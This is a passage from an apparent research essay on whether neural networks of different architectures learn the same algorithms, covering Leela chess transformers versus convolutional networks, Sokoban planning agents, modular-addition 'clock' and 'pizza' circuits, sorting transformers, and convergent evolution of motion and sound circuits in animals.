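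The gap between BT1 and BT2 shows why transformers shouldn't be treated as a single architecture. BT2 is 110 points stronger than BT1 despite having fewer weights. It has more attention heads and a component that adapts attention to the geometry of the position. Comparing T78 with only one transformer wouldn't show whether the findings applied to transformers in general.

### Chessformer

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing a matched pair. Their transformer, Leela-CF, treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They compared it with Leela-CNN, a convolutional network of almost the same size, in two ways. In the first, the network plays the move it gives the highest probability. In the second, it evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the move with the best predicted result, which amounts to one step of search outside the network.

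| | Leela-CNN | Leela-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 195 million | 191 million |
| Elo, most probable move | 2096 | 2374 |
| Puzzles solved, most probable move | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| Elo, best predicted result | 2168 | 2466 |
| Puzzles solved, best predicted result | 92.5% | 97.2% |

In the full engine, replacing Leela-CNN with Leela-CF added between 105 and 112 Elo points, depending on the time allowed.

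If the transformer were better at puzzles because it already did this one step of search internally, adding the step should help it less. Its puzzle score does rise by fewer points, but only because it failed fewer puzzles to begin with. The step cuts the number of failed puzzles by a little under 60% in both networks. This doesn't rule out more look-ahead in the transformer, since the puzzles it fails are probably harder, but the strength figures provide no clear evidence of it.

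The training data probably differed too. Leela-CF learned from games that Leela generated in April 2024. Leela-CNN is probably T78, a network from 2021, because the two have the same size and need the same amount of computation. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that their transformers became equally strong whether they learned from games by convolutional networks or by other transformers. A matched test could therefore train both architectures on the same games without obviously favouring either, although equally strong networks may still have different circuits.

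Monroe and colleagues also argue that square tokens make a network easier to analyse, because every activation vector belongs to one square and every attention weight to a pair of squares. In their design, the score that determines how much square *i* attends to square *j* is the sum of two parts:

score(*i*,*j*) = content(*i*,*j*) + geometry(*i*,*j*).

The content part depends on the activations at the two squares, while the geometry part comes from a compressed summary of the whole board. Over 30,000 positions, the geometry part for a given square was similar from one position to the next, with an average correlation of 0.77, but had almost no correlation between different squares in the same position. The content part had a correlation of only 0.23 for the same square across positions, but 0.82 between different squares in the same position. A researcher can therefore partly separate whether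 a rook could move between two squares from whether a piece matters in the current position.

Monroe and colleagues also broke some of the network's computation into sparse features and located each feature on the board. One feature marks squares from which the player's knight could give check. They call these results preliminary and leave open how the two parts of attention support planning.

But the convolutional Sokoban agents also have one activation vector per square, so the advantage comes mainly from the attention weights. Having one token per square also doesn't guarantee that information stays on the relevant square. In BT4's layer 12, about half the heads attend to b2, b4 and a3 from all over the board, and the Leela Chess Zero project suggests that the network may use these squares to store information about the whole position.

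### Looking for plans in a convolutional Leela

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, searched for planning features in a convolutional Leela network. Poupart ran the network on a starting position and on a later position from each of two continuations, one better than the other, then broke the activations into features. A linear probe that used these features to predict whether the later position came from the better continuation had an F1 score of 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

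Even a high score would not have shown look-ahead, because the network received the later position as input and so did not have to anticipate it. Poupart found some features that seemed to concern threats and piece safety, but did not test whether those features affect the network's moves.

Patching would be a better test. In the knight sacrifice that Jenner and colleagues studied, information about the future rook move to h4 affects the decision to play the knight to g6. Attention can carry that information directly from h4 to g6. In a convolutional network with 3×3 filters, it would have to pass through other squares, most directly g5 or h5. Patching those squares between the right layers should change the move, unless the network sends the information through averages over the whole board.

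Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a large convolutional Leela. A blog post, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), introduces software for extending Jenner and colleagues' experiments to other Leela networks. It notes that the Leela project has released many architectures, sizes and checkpoints, and proposes a systematic comparison as future work. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines a related case, ladders in Leela Zero, a convolutional network that plays Go. Ladders are forced sequences of moves that can run diagonally across the whole board.

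### How to build a matched test

Sokoban is a better game than chess for a first test, because researchers already know in detail how one convolutional agent, the DRC, plans in it. But the DRC is also recurrent, so any difference between it and an ordinary transformer could come from either convolution or recurrence. The test therefore needs four designs: a convolutional ResNet, an ordinary transformer, a convolutional recurrent agent and a transformer that repeats its layers.

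All four should receive the board in the same format and choose moves through the same kind of output. In chess, the kind of output could itself affect where a network stores future moves. Jenner and colleagues looked for a future move at its starting and landing squares because Leela's transformer scores a move from those two squares. AlphaZero's network produces the scores for all of a piece's moves at the piece's starting square, so storing a future move at its landing square would be less useful.

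Giving the agents the same data is harder, because in reinforcement learning an agent's moves determine which positions it sees. Two agents soon have different experience even if they start on the same levels. Researchers could avoid this by training all the agents to copy one fixed set of solutions, but the agents might then copy the planning method of whatever produced those solutions. Running the test both ways would be best, since a difference that appeared only under reinforcement learning could come from the agents' experience rather than directly from their architecture.

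Training four designs at three sizes, with five random seeds per size, would require 60 networks. Researchers usually can't match the number of weights, the amount of computation and the number of layers at once, so they would have to vary them separately. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) varies the depth of chess transformers while keeping the number of weights fixed, because deeper networks may be able to carry out more search steps.

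The team should then match checkpoints by strength. If the transformer learns three times as slowly, it would be much weaker than the convolutional agent after 50 million steps. A single measure of strength isn't enough. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a small transformer rated 2105, almost the same as Leela-CNN's 2096 in the later study. Both studies anchored their ratings to the same engine and used puzzles from the same source, but the small transformer solved only 65.3% of its puzzles, compared with 82.1% for Leela-CNN. Sokoban agents should therefore have similar solve rates on easy, medium and hard levels, and preferably solve many of the same levels.

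Differences between random seeds provide the baseline. Let *C* and *C*′ be two convolutional agents with different seeds, *T* and *T*′ two transformers, and *d* any measure of how differently two agents plan. The effect of architecture is then

*d*(*C*,*T*) − ½[*d*(*C*,*C*′) + *d*(*T*,*T*′)].

For example, *d* could be the share of levels on which two agents build a route in a different order. If it is 30% between architectures, 12% between convolutional agents and 16% between transformers, the average within architectures is 14%, and architecture accounts for the remaining 16 percentage points. For similarity scores, subtracting the within-architecture average will probably not be enough, because networks can cluster by architecture even when they use the same algorithm. Every test should also include untrained networks, to show how much of a result comes from the design alone.

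Each agent would then undergo the same three kinds of measurement. Single-square probes would try to predict the planned directions of the boxes and the agent. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a strict control for such probes. It studies an image-generating model that draws its chosen chess move on a picture of the board. Probes on the model's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than probes that received the whole board and the correct first move. A Sokoban probe should have to beat the same kind of baseline, since a good agent's later moves are often easy to predict from its first move.

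Next, researchers would edit the arrows and check whether the agent follows the new route, using random edits of the same size for comparison. Finally, they would decode the plan after every layer or tick, erase parts of it before it is finished, and swap unfinished plans between agents. These last experiments matter most because two agents can reach the same plan by different methods.

### Four possible results

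The agents might represent the same concepts but compute them in a different order. In Sokoban, if a box's route grew from 6 to 12 squares, the convolutional agent would need roughly twice as many layers to complete it, while the transformer would need only one or two more because it would join separate segments. The algorithms would differ, so weak universality would not hold. Researchers could look for the same arrows in a new architecture, but they would have to work out again how it constructs them.

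If the two agents plan in the same order but use different parts, only weak universality holds. In that case, both would extend a route from the box and the target, one square per layer. In the convolutional agent, removing the filter that extends routes to the right would stop rightward growth. In the transformer, removing the attention weight between two neighbouring squares would stop the route from growing between them. Given a suitable translation between their activations, one agent should complete a half-finished route taken from the other.

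Third, the algorithms might converge only in large networks. Suppose researchers erase the arrow beside the target early in the computation. In agents with a million weights, this might stop the route from extending backward from the target in the convolutional agent but have little effect in the transformer. With 50 million weights, it would stop the route from extending in both. Small networks would then be a poor guide to large ones in at least one architecture. The agents compared at each size have to play equally well, or the convergence could simply reflect better play. The opposite trend is also plausible, since the smallest vision models in *Dogs aren't Cars* were the most alike.

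The agents could also start out alike and diverge during training. At a solve rate of 40%, both might plan only the next few pushes and send each box to the nearest target. At 90%, the convolutional agent would extend long routes square by square while the transformer joined route segments, and they would begin to fail on different levels. This would suggest that any network learns the easy parts of the game similarly, and that architecture matters more once the agent needs long plans. An analysis of an early checkpoint could then badly mislead us about the finished agent.

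These results can occur together. For example, the recurrent designs might share an algorithm at every size while the designs that run each layer once converge only when they are large.

### Differences that come from the tools

Convolutional agents are easier to interpret through their individual channels, while transformers are easier to interpret through their individual attention heads. In AlphaZero's convolutional network, for example, each block ends by setting negative values to zero separately in each channel, which encourages individual channels to take on a meaning. The filters are also the same on every board, so a researcher can see from the weights that, for example, activation in one channel moves one square to the right. In a transformer, individual entries of an activation vector often have no clear meaning, but the attention weights show which squares exchange information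 on a particular board.

Taufeeque and colleagues described the DRC, a convolutional network, in terms of channels and kernels, while Jenner and colleagues described Leela, a transformer, in terms of squares and heads. Suppose a transformer has a head that passes information to each square from its left-hand neighbour whenever that neighbour holds an arrow pointing right. This head does the same job as a forward extension kernel. But researchers studying attention might report a head that moves information between squares, while those studying channels might report a kernel that extends plans, and a reader could easily count these as two algorithms.

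Even a tool that works on both architectures can favour one of them. McGrath and colleagues used probes that read the whole board but had to rely on few activations. In their example, a channel becomes active wherever the opponent's queen is open to capture. Such a probe may learn only the squares where this happens most often and miss the others, although the network has all the information. The probe would do better on a network that gathers the same fact in one place. A probe that reads one square at a time, with the same weights everywhere, avoids this problem but can miss facts that the network stores on other squares, as BT4 may do on b2, b4 and a3.

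Sparse features make the two architectures easier to compare. Poupart extracted them from a convolutional Leela network, and Lin and colleagues used them to trace computations through a transformer. But the methods for analyzing transformers are now much more advanced, so a transformer may appear to have a richer planning mechanism only because researchers can see more of it.

Researchers could check the tools on networks whose algorithm is already known. They could construct a convolutional network and a transformer that both extend routes from each end, as Sun and Toneva constructed transformers with known sorting and counting algorithms. If the analysis produced two different algorithms, the error would come from the tools.

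Intermediate architectures would also help explain the difference between the agents. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave trained convolutional networks for Leela with filters shaped like the moves of chess pieces, and the best version combined knight, rook and bishop filters. A Sokoban agent could use filters that span whole rows and columns. Researchers could still read it channel by channel, but information would cross the board much faster than in a DRC. If this agent joined distant segments as the transformer did, the reach of its filters would be the likely cause. If it still extended routes one square at a time, the difference would have to come from some other property of attention or from the tools.

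## When networks converge on other tasks

Researchers have compared networks in much more detail on arithmetic, sorting and language than on planning. Arithmetic is especially useful because mathematicians understand the possible solutions and training hundreds of networks takes little compute. The results show how often networks that give the same answers also share a method, and how easily researchers can disagree about whether they do, but they can't establish what two planning agents would learn.

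### Adding hours on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. Small networks trained on this task often learn to place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, the number *t* is at an angle of 30*t* degrees, with coordinates (cos 30*t*°, sin 30*t*°).

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to add on such a circle. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer, adds the angles. To add 1 and 3, it starts with the points (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1) and uses the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

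cos(30° + 90°) = 0.87 · 0 − 0.5 · 1 = −0.5

sin(30° + 90°) = 0.5 · 0 + 0.87 · 1 = 0.87.

The point (−0.5, 0.87) is the position of 4. The formulas multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes easy because it multiplies activations together.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. For 1 and 3, the average is (0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 60°. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its average on the same line through the centre. For 0 and 4, the average is also at 60° but closer to the centre, and for 6 and 10 it is on the opposite side, at 240°. The network therefore has to find which line the average is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into. Doubling the angle gives the answer, because 2 × 60° and 2 × 240° both point to 120°, the position of 4.

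A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For the average (*x*, *y*) = (0.43, 0.75), it computes

|*x*| − |*y*| = −0.32 and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2 = 0.61.

This point is at 117°, and the nearest number is again 4. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

But the pizza algorithm has a blind spot. On the clock, 5 + 11 also equals 4, but 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their average is exactly at the centre. So is the average of 0 and 6, which add up to 6. The scores that the two algorithms give a possible answer *c* show the difference:

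clock: cos(30°(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(15°(*a* − *b*))| · cos(30°(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza gives it 0.87 for 1 + 3, 0.5 for 0 + 4, and 0 for 5 + 11. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, including one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention that weighted every position equally. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. The ordinary transformer was 100% accurate with three circles, and its scores for correct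 answers depended much less on the distance between the inputs than the fixed-attention network's did.

They then trained networks with various mixtures of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. A modest change in architecture therefore seemed to change the algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles at all.

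### A shared recipe with a missing step

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. Chughtai and colleagues based their distinction between weak and strong universality on networks that learned to combine such operations. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network turns the operations *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*). It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

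tr(ρ(*ab*) · ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*. On the 12-hour clock, the matrices are rotations. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the score is exactly twice the clock's.

This description fitted both transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention or convolution, on all seven groups the team tested. But each group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with different random seeds differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order. The transformers consistently learned fewer sets than the MLPs, despite having more weights. Chughtai and colleagues therefore found evidence for weak universality but against strong universality.

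Their description doesn't explain how ReLU units multiply two matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed a different algorithm, based on subsets of the group called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had found real properties of the same neurons, and identified a more detailed structure that accounts for both.

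Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by writing a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network, faster than checking every input. They trained 100 networks to combine reorderings of five items. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, while the one based on the coset explanation guaranteed no minimum accuracy for any of them. Every network had the properties that the two earlier teams described, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. A description can therefore fit every network and still leave out a step in which the networks differ.

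Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's causal experiments on a network for which the coset explanation can't be correct, and got qualitatively similar results. Successful edits to a Sokoban agent's plan are likewise compatible with more than one planning algorithm.

### Are the clock and the pizza different algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders can be enough to identify it. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks' approximate version, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together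 single out one. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs. The number of different circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. The researchers compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that both run breadth-first search but store their data differently.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* claims that the two types of network are even more similar. It analyses hundreds of new networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In the first hidden layer, just before the ReLU step, both published networks had the disc of averaged positions that defines the pizza. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each group of neurons. In the new networks too, neurons behaved almost the same way with fixed and learned attention. The paper concludes that the clock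 is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

An MLP that received the two numbers side by side instead kept their positions separate, on a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. For 1 + 3, it held the four values (0.87, 0.5, 0, 1), while a disc holds only the sum of the two positions, (0.87, 1.5). Since adding the positions on the torus gives the point on the disc, the paper treats the two shapes as members of one family and cites this as support for universality.

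The evidence for a shared disc is strong, but it doesn't show that the rest of the computation is the same. Zhong and colleagues measured a clear difference in how the two networks' scores depend on the distance between the inputs, and two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently. Grouping the disc with the torus also hides an important difference. On a single circle, the torus keeps 5 + 11 and 0 + 6 separate, but the disc puts them at the same point, so no later layer can distinguish them.

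The answer therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Do the "clock" and "pizza" networks match? | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Combines several rough clues into one answer | Yes | How the number of circles grows with the modulus |
| Averages two positions in the first hidden layer | Yes | Which inputs activate a neuron most |
| Gives lower scores to inputs that are far apart | Only partly | Which sums it is most likely to get wrong |
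| Uses a particular set of circles | No, even with the same architecture | What removing one circle will damage |

The same applies to planning. A convolutional agent and a transformer could both fit the description "extends routes from boxes and targets". Researchers would then know what to look for in the transformer, but not whether its plans also fade after 10 to 15 squares, as they do in the DRC.

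Sometimes an apparent difference comes only from how researchers arrange the data. Transformers trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, while those trained on addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by these exponents turns multiplication into addition.

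Conversely, a method that small networks share may not appear in a large one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. The model first computes an ordinary sum and then converts it, so ten o'clock plus five hours becomes 15 and then 3. Small transformers trained only on modular addition compute the final answer in one step. Llama probably reuses ordinary addition because many other tasks require it.

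### Comparing language models

Several studies of language models compare architectures directly. Wang and colleagues found closely analogous circuits in Mamba and a transformer for a task called induction. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" by finding the earlier "Ada" and copying what came next. They concluded that both architectures use the same algorithm, apart from Mamba's one-position delay. But they did not measure how similar the circuits were, and they acknowledge that their method finds only some of each model's features. Rarer features might differ more.

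*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports much less favourable results. The activations of Mamba and a transformer had a similarity of 0.78, but their functions had a similarity of only 0.23, and just 5% of features transferred. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but features that look alike may still function differently.

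Transformers can also differ from one another, which is another reason not to treat them as a single architecture. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights determine which of two numbers is larger. Models from the Qwen family all relied on a few attention heads. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

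The best-controlled comparison concerns how models represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) examined the vectors that language models assign to the numbers 0 to 999. Parts of these vectors repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The team found this pattern in every system they examined, including transformers, Mamba and simple word-embedding methods. It even appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

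To test whether the pattern was useful, the researchers trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its vector. The networks had about 300 million weights each and learned from the same text. For division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, the probe was right about 87% of the time for a transformer and 80% for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network with a linear memory update. The probe did no better than guessing for an LSTM, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

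The strength of the pattern depends on the distance between the average positions of groups, such as numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4, and not on the spread within each group. Two groups whose averages are one unit apart are easy to separate if each spreads over a tenth of a unit, but they overlap almost completely if each spreads over a hundred units in the same direction. Fu and colleagues proved that the repeating pattern is necessary for a linear probe to work, but not sufficient.

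Both recurrent networks with linear memory did well, and residual connections helped the LSTM too, so recurrence alone was not the cause. The training text also mattered. When the team replaced every number in the text with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies, the transformer still learned the repeating pattern, but the probes failed. Being able to read a number's last digit with a probe doesn't prove that a model can do arithmetic, but the transformer trained on the original text later learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers noticeably faster than the one trained on random numbers.

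This result is a reason to be cautious about broader claims of convergence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models of different designs, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers at EPFL objected that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even without real convergence. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items close together.

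Other evidence suggests that vision models share some learned structure. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), the features of 162 trained models had an average universality score of 0.196, compared with 0.031 for features taken directly from the pixels. Outputs can match even more closely, as in an example from *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), where image generators based on convolutional networks and on a transformer produce identical pictures from the same random starting noise. But similar representations and outputs don't show whether the models use the same steps to get from one to the other.

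### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for a network's core, the smallest part of its activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. In the simplest experiment, three transformers with the same architecture but different random seeds learned to predict a sequence with four possible states, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Their weights were almost completely different, but each network needed only 3 of its 64 activation dimensions. After a change of coordinates, the correlation between these cores was about 0.99.

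The cores would have matched almost regardless of how the networks worked. A network that solves the task has to distinguish four states, and four points span at most three dimensions. A linear transformation and a shift can map any four such points exactly onto any other four, as long as neither set lies in a plane. The cores do confirm that all three networks track the current state, which any good solution must do.

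Schiffman's results on modular addition are more informative. Three transformers all learned rotations, but used different numbers and sets of them. With continued training and a penalty on large weights, their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, although the number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed. The networks were storing more and more copies of the same computation. This lowers the penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights. One rotation of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten of strength 0.1 add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Removing one component could therefore make an early checkpoint fail but barely affect a later one, even though both use the same method.

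Schiffman found that in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, a single direction in the activations largely determined whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, and reversing that direction reversed the preference. Schiffman also found shared cores for completing a sentence with the right person's name, the task on which Sun and Toneva found little equivalence between GPT-2 and Pythia. The two studies compared mostly different models and tested different things. Networks can pass similar information through a small shared space even if different circuits compute it.

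*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features match between networks trained from different random seeds after a suitable rotation of the activations. If so, probes and steering directions should transfer after the same rotation, while findings about particular weights or components should transfer less well.

When transformers learn to sort, different random seeds can lead to different algorithms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the networks they compared were perfectly accurate on random lists of that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks, which they call single-stage, still sorted perfectly, while the others, which they call two-stage, almost never produced a correct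 list. Only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists.

The difference comes from numbers that are close together. At each step, the network has to find the next number in the sorted list. In a single-stage network, attention spreads over several nearby candidates and the later layers choose among them, which fails when the candidates are too close. Longer lists have smaller gaps. The average gap is about 7.6 for 16 numbers chosen from 1 to 128 and about 2 for 64 numbers, and with all 128 every gap is 1. Single-stage networks fail even on short lists of consecutive numbers, which almost never occur in training. In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer handles small gaps. For larger gaps, it seems to give the second layer a rough upper limit, which leaves fewer numbers to choose from.

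Starting weights determined which algorithm appeared. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer started at 0.013, and none did when the first layer started at 0.012 instead. Using both layers isn't always better, since single-stage networks did better on longer lists in the related task of finding the smallest number in a list.

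The sorting networks differed mainly on inputs that were rare in training, so comparing planning agents on ordinary levels could easily miss a split like this. Levels with unusually long routes or crowded boxes would be a better test.

### Why hard tasks might force agreement

There is also a theoretical argument for convergence. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins proposed the contravariance principle: harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of it. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear transformation and a shift turn one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match apart from scaling.

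Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises, and the proof for ReLU networks works because no linear transformation can remove this bend. If two networks match linearly both before and after the ReLU step, their bends must be in the same places, so their neurons must match. The second theorem is that, for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at all earlier layers.

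The strength of the guarantee depends on how much of the network the task requires:

share of matched neurons ≥ *m*/*d*,

where *d* is the number of neurons in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of that design can solve the task. If a task requires 30 neurons, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 75% of a layer of 40, but only 3% of a layer of 1,000.

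This makes minimality a strong assumption, since researchers usually train networks with plenty of spare capacity. In Schiffman's experiments, a penalty on large weights made the networks more redundant. The theorems also assume that the two networks have similar layers, and that each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed function to every neuron. Attention doesn't fit this form because it multiplies activations by each other, so we can't infer much from the theorems about whether a convolutional agent and a transformer should agree.

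Research on recurrent networks supports the principle only at a high level of description. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that networks with different architectures largely shared strategies, but not the geometry of their activations. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the tasks were simple enough to require few neurons, and the theorems guarantee little for such tasks. But it shows that the number of solutions depends on whether we count strategies or the activations that implement them.

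The sorting results also suggest that difficulty has a more complicated effect. When Gatmiry and colleagues used numbers up to 64, nearly all the networks became single-stage. With numbers up to 512, most became two-stage, and at intermediate sizes both types were common. Making the task harder therefore increased the variety at first, then seemed to reduce it, at least by this rough two-way classification. Capacity also mattered. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32 activations per position became two-stage, and none with 80 did.

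Sokoban and chess are much harder than these tasks, which should make networks more likely to converge. But the planning networks may be far from minimal. If some of the DRC's 20 box channels are copies of others, a second agent could solve the same levels without a counterpart for each channel.

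## Convergent evolution in brains

If hard problems have few good solutions, animals from separate lineages should often evolve similar brain circuits for the same problem. Similarity that evolves separately is called convergence, as in the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. But species can also be similar because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor, as with the matching bones in human arms and whale flippers. This is called homology.

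A circuit shared by several species is evidence that a problem forces its solution only if the circuit evolved separately in each lineage. Suppose ten circuit designs would work equally well. A thousand species may share one of them because they inherited it from a common ancestor, but together they count as a single draw from the ten. If three lineages each evolved a circuit separately, all three would match by chance only once in a hundred times, so a match would suggest that fewer than ten designs work.

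A structure can also be homologous in one respect and convergent in another. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but that ancestor couldn't fly, so their wings are convergent. Most comparisons between brains involve both homology and convergence.

### Detecting motion

A light-sensitive cell registers brightness at only one point, so a circuit needs at least two points to detect motion. Suppose a bright spot crosses point A and reaches point B 20 milliseconds later. If the circuit delays A's signal by 20 milliseconds, both signals arrive together, and a cell that multiplies them responds:

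response(*t*) = *A*(*t* − 20) · *B*(*t*).

A spot moving from B to A produces no response, because the delayed signal from A arrives 40 milliseconds after the signal from B. Suppression can achieve the same result:

response(*t*) = *A*(*t*) · [1 − *B*(*t* − 20)].

Here a delayed signal from B cancels the cell's response to A, but only if the spot comes from B. Researchers derived the multiplying version from work on beetles and the suppressing version from work on rabbits. *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain* describes both as delay-and-compare circuits that produce a preference for one direction in different ways. As with the clock and the pizza, whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on the level of description.

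Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, list three similarities between flies and mammals. Both process brightening and darkening in separate pathways, compare signals with different timing within each pathway, and then merge the pathways into four groups of neurons, one each for up, down, left and right. But they use different cells to do this. In flies, two cell types in the brain's optic lobe, T4 and T5, do much of the computation. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes four subtypes of T4 cells for brightening and four of T5 cells for darkening. In mammals, the computation takes place in the retina and depends on starburst amacrine cells.

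Flies and mice detect motion with similar circuits. The last common ancestor of insects and mammals lived about 550 million years ago, so convergence is plausible. But the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision* notes that this ancestor may already have had such a circuit. If so, the best-known example of a problem forcing separate lineages to evolve the same solution would be a case of shared inheritance.

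The match is also less exact than the four directions suggest. *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* found that six groups describe the fly's T4 and T5 cells better than four, which fits the six-sided lattice of its eye. The preferred directions change gradually across the eye and match the patterns of motion that the fly's own movement produces. The mouse retina is organised on the same principle, a similarity the paper calls convergent evolution, but it encodes different patterns, perhaps because mice walk rather than fly.

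Cells inherited from a common ancestor can do different jobs in different species. *The vertebrate retina* reports signs of starburst cells in all vertebrates, and the connections to these cells in mice and rabbits are adapted to the animals' different eye sizes. But zebrafish starburst cells don't seem to respond strongly to the direction of motion, according to Yoshimatsu and Baden's *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* (2024). Finding a familiar part in another species, or a familiar channel in another network, therefore doesn't establish that it has the same function.

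### Locating sounds

Barn owls and mammals both locate sounds partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear. If the ears are 20 centimetres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the far ear about 0.6 milliseconds after the near one. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure such delays, and by 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi had found one much like it in barn owls. Nerve fibres from the two ears run along a row of neurons in opposite directions, and each neuron responds most when both signals reach it together. A neuron whose path from the left ear takes 0.1 milliseconds longer therefore responds most to sounds that reach the left ear 0.1 milliseconds earlier. The most active neuron in the row indicates the sound's direction.

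Small mammals seem to use a different code. In 2001, David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many neurons in guinea pigs respond best to delays near or beyond the largest that the animal's head can produce. Each side of the brain has a broadly tuned population, and the balance of activity between the two gives the direction, so no single neuron stands for "slightly to the left". Researchers still dispute parts of this account.

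Ears with eardrums evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals, so the two circuits probably did too. Both compare arrival times but represent the answer differently, as in weak universality without strong universality. In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated that the best code depends on the size of the head and the frequency of the sound, so owls and guinea pigs may be solving slightly different problems. But chickens have small heads and seem to use a map like the owl's, which suggests that ancestry also matters.

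### The bird pallium and the mammalian cortex

Some birds rival non-human primates in intelligence but lack a neocortex, the layered, folded outer sheet of the brain that supports much of mammalian thought. Both the neocortex and its counterparts in birds develop from the pallium, the upper part of the embryonic forebrain. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago.

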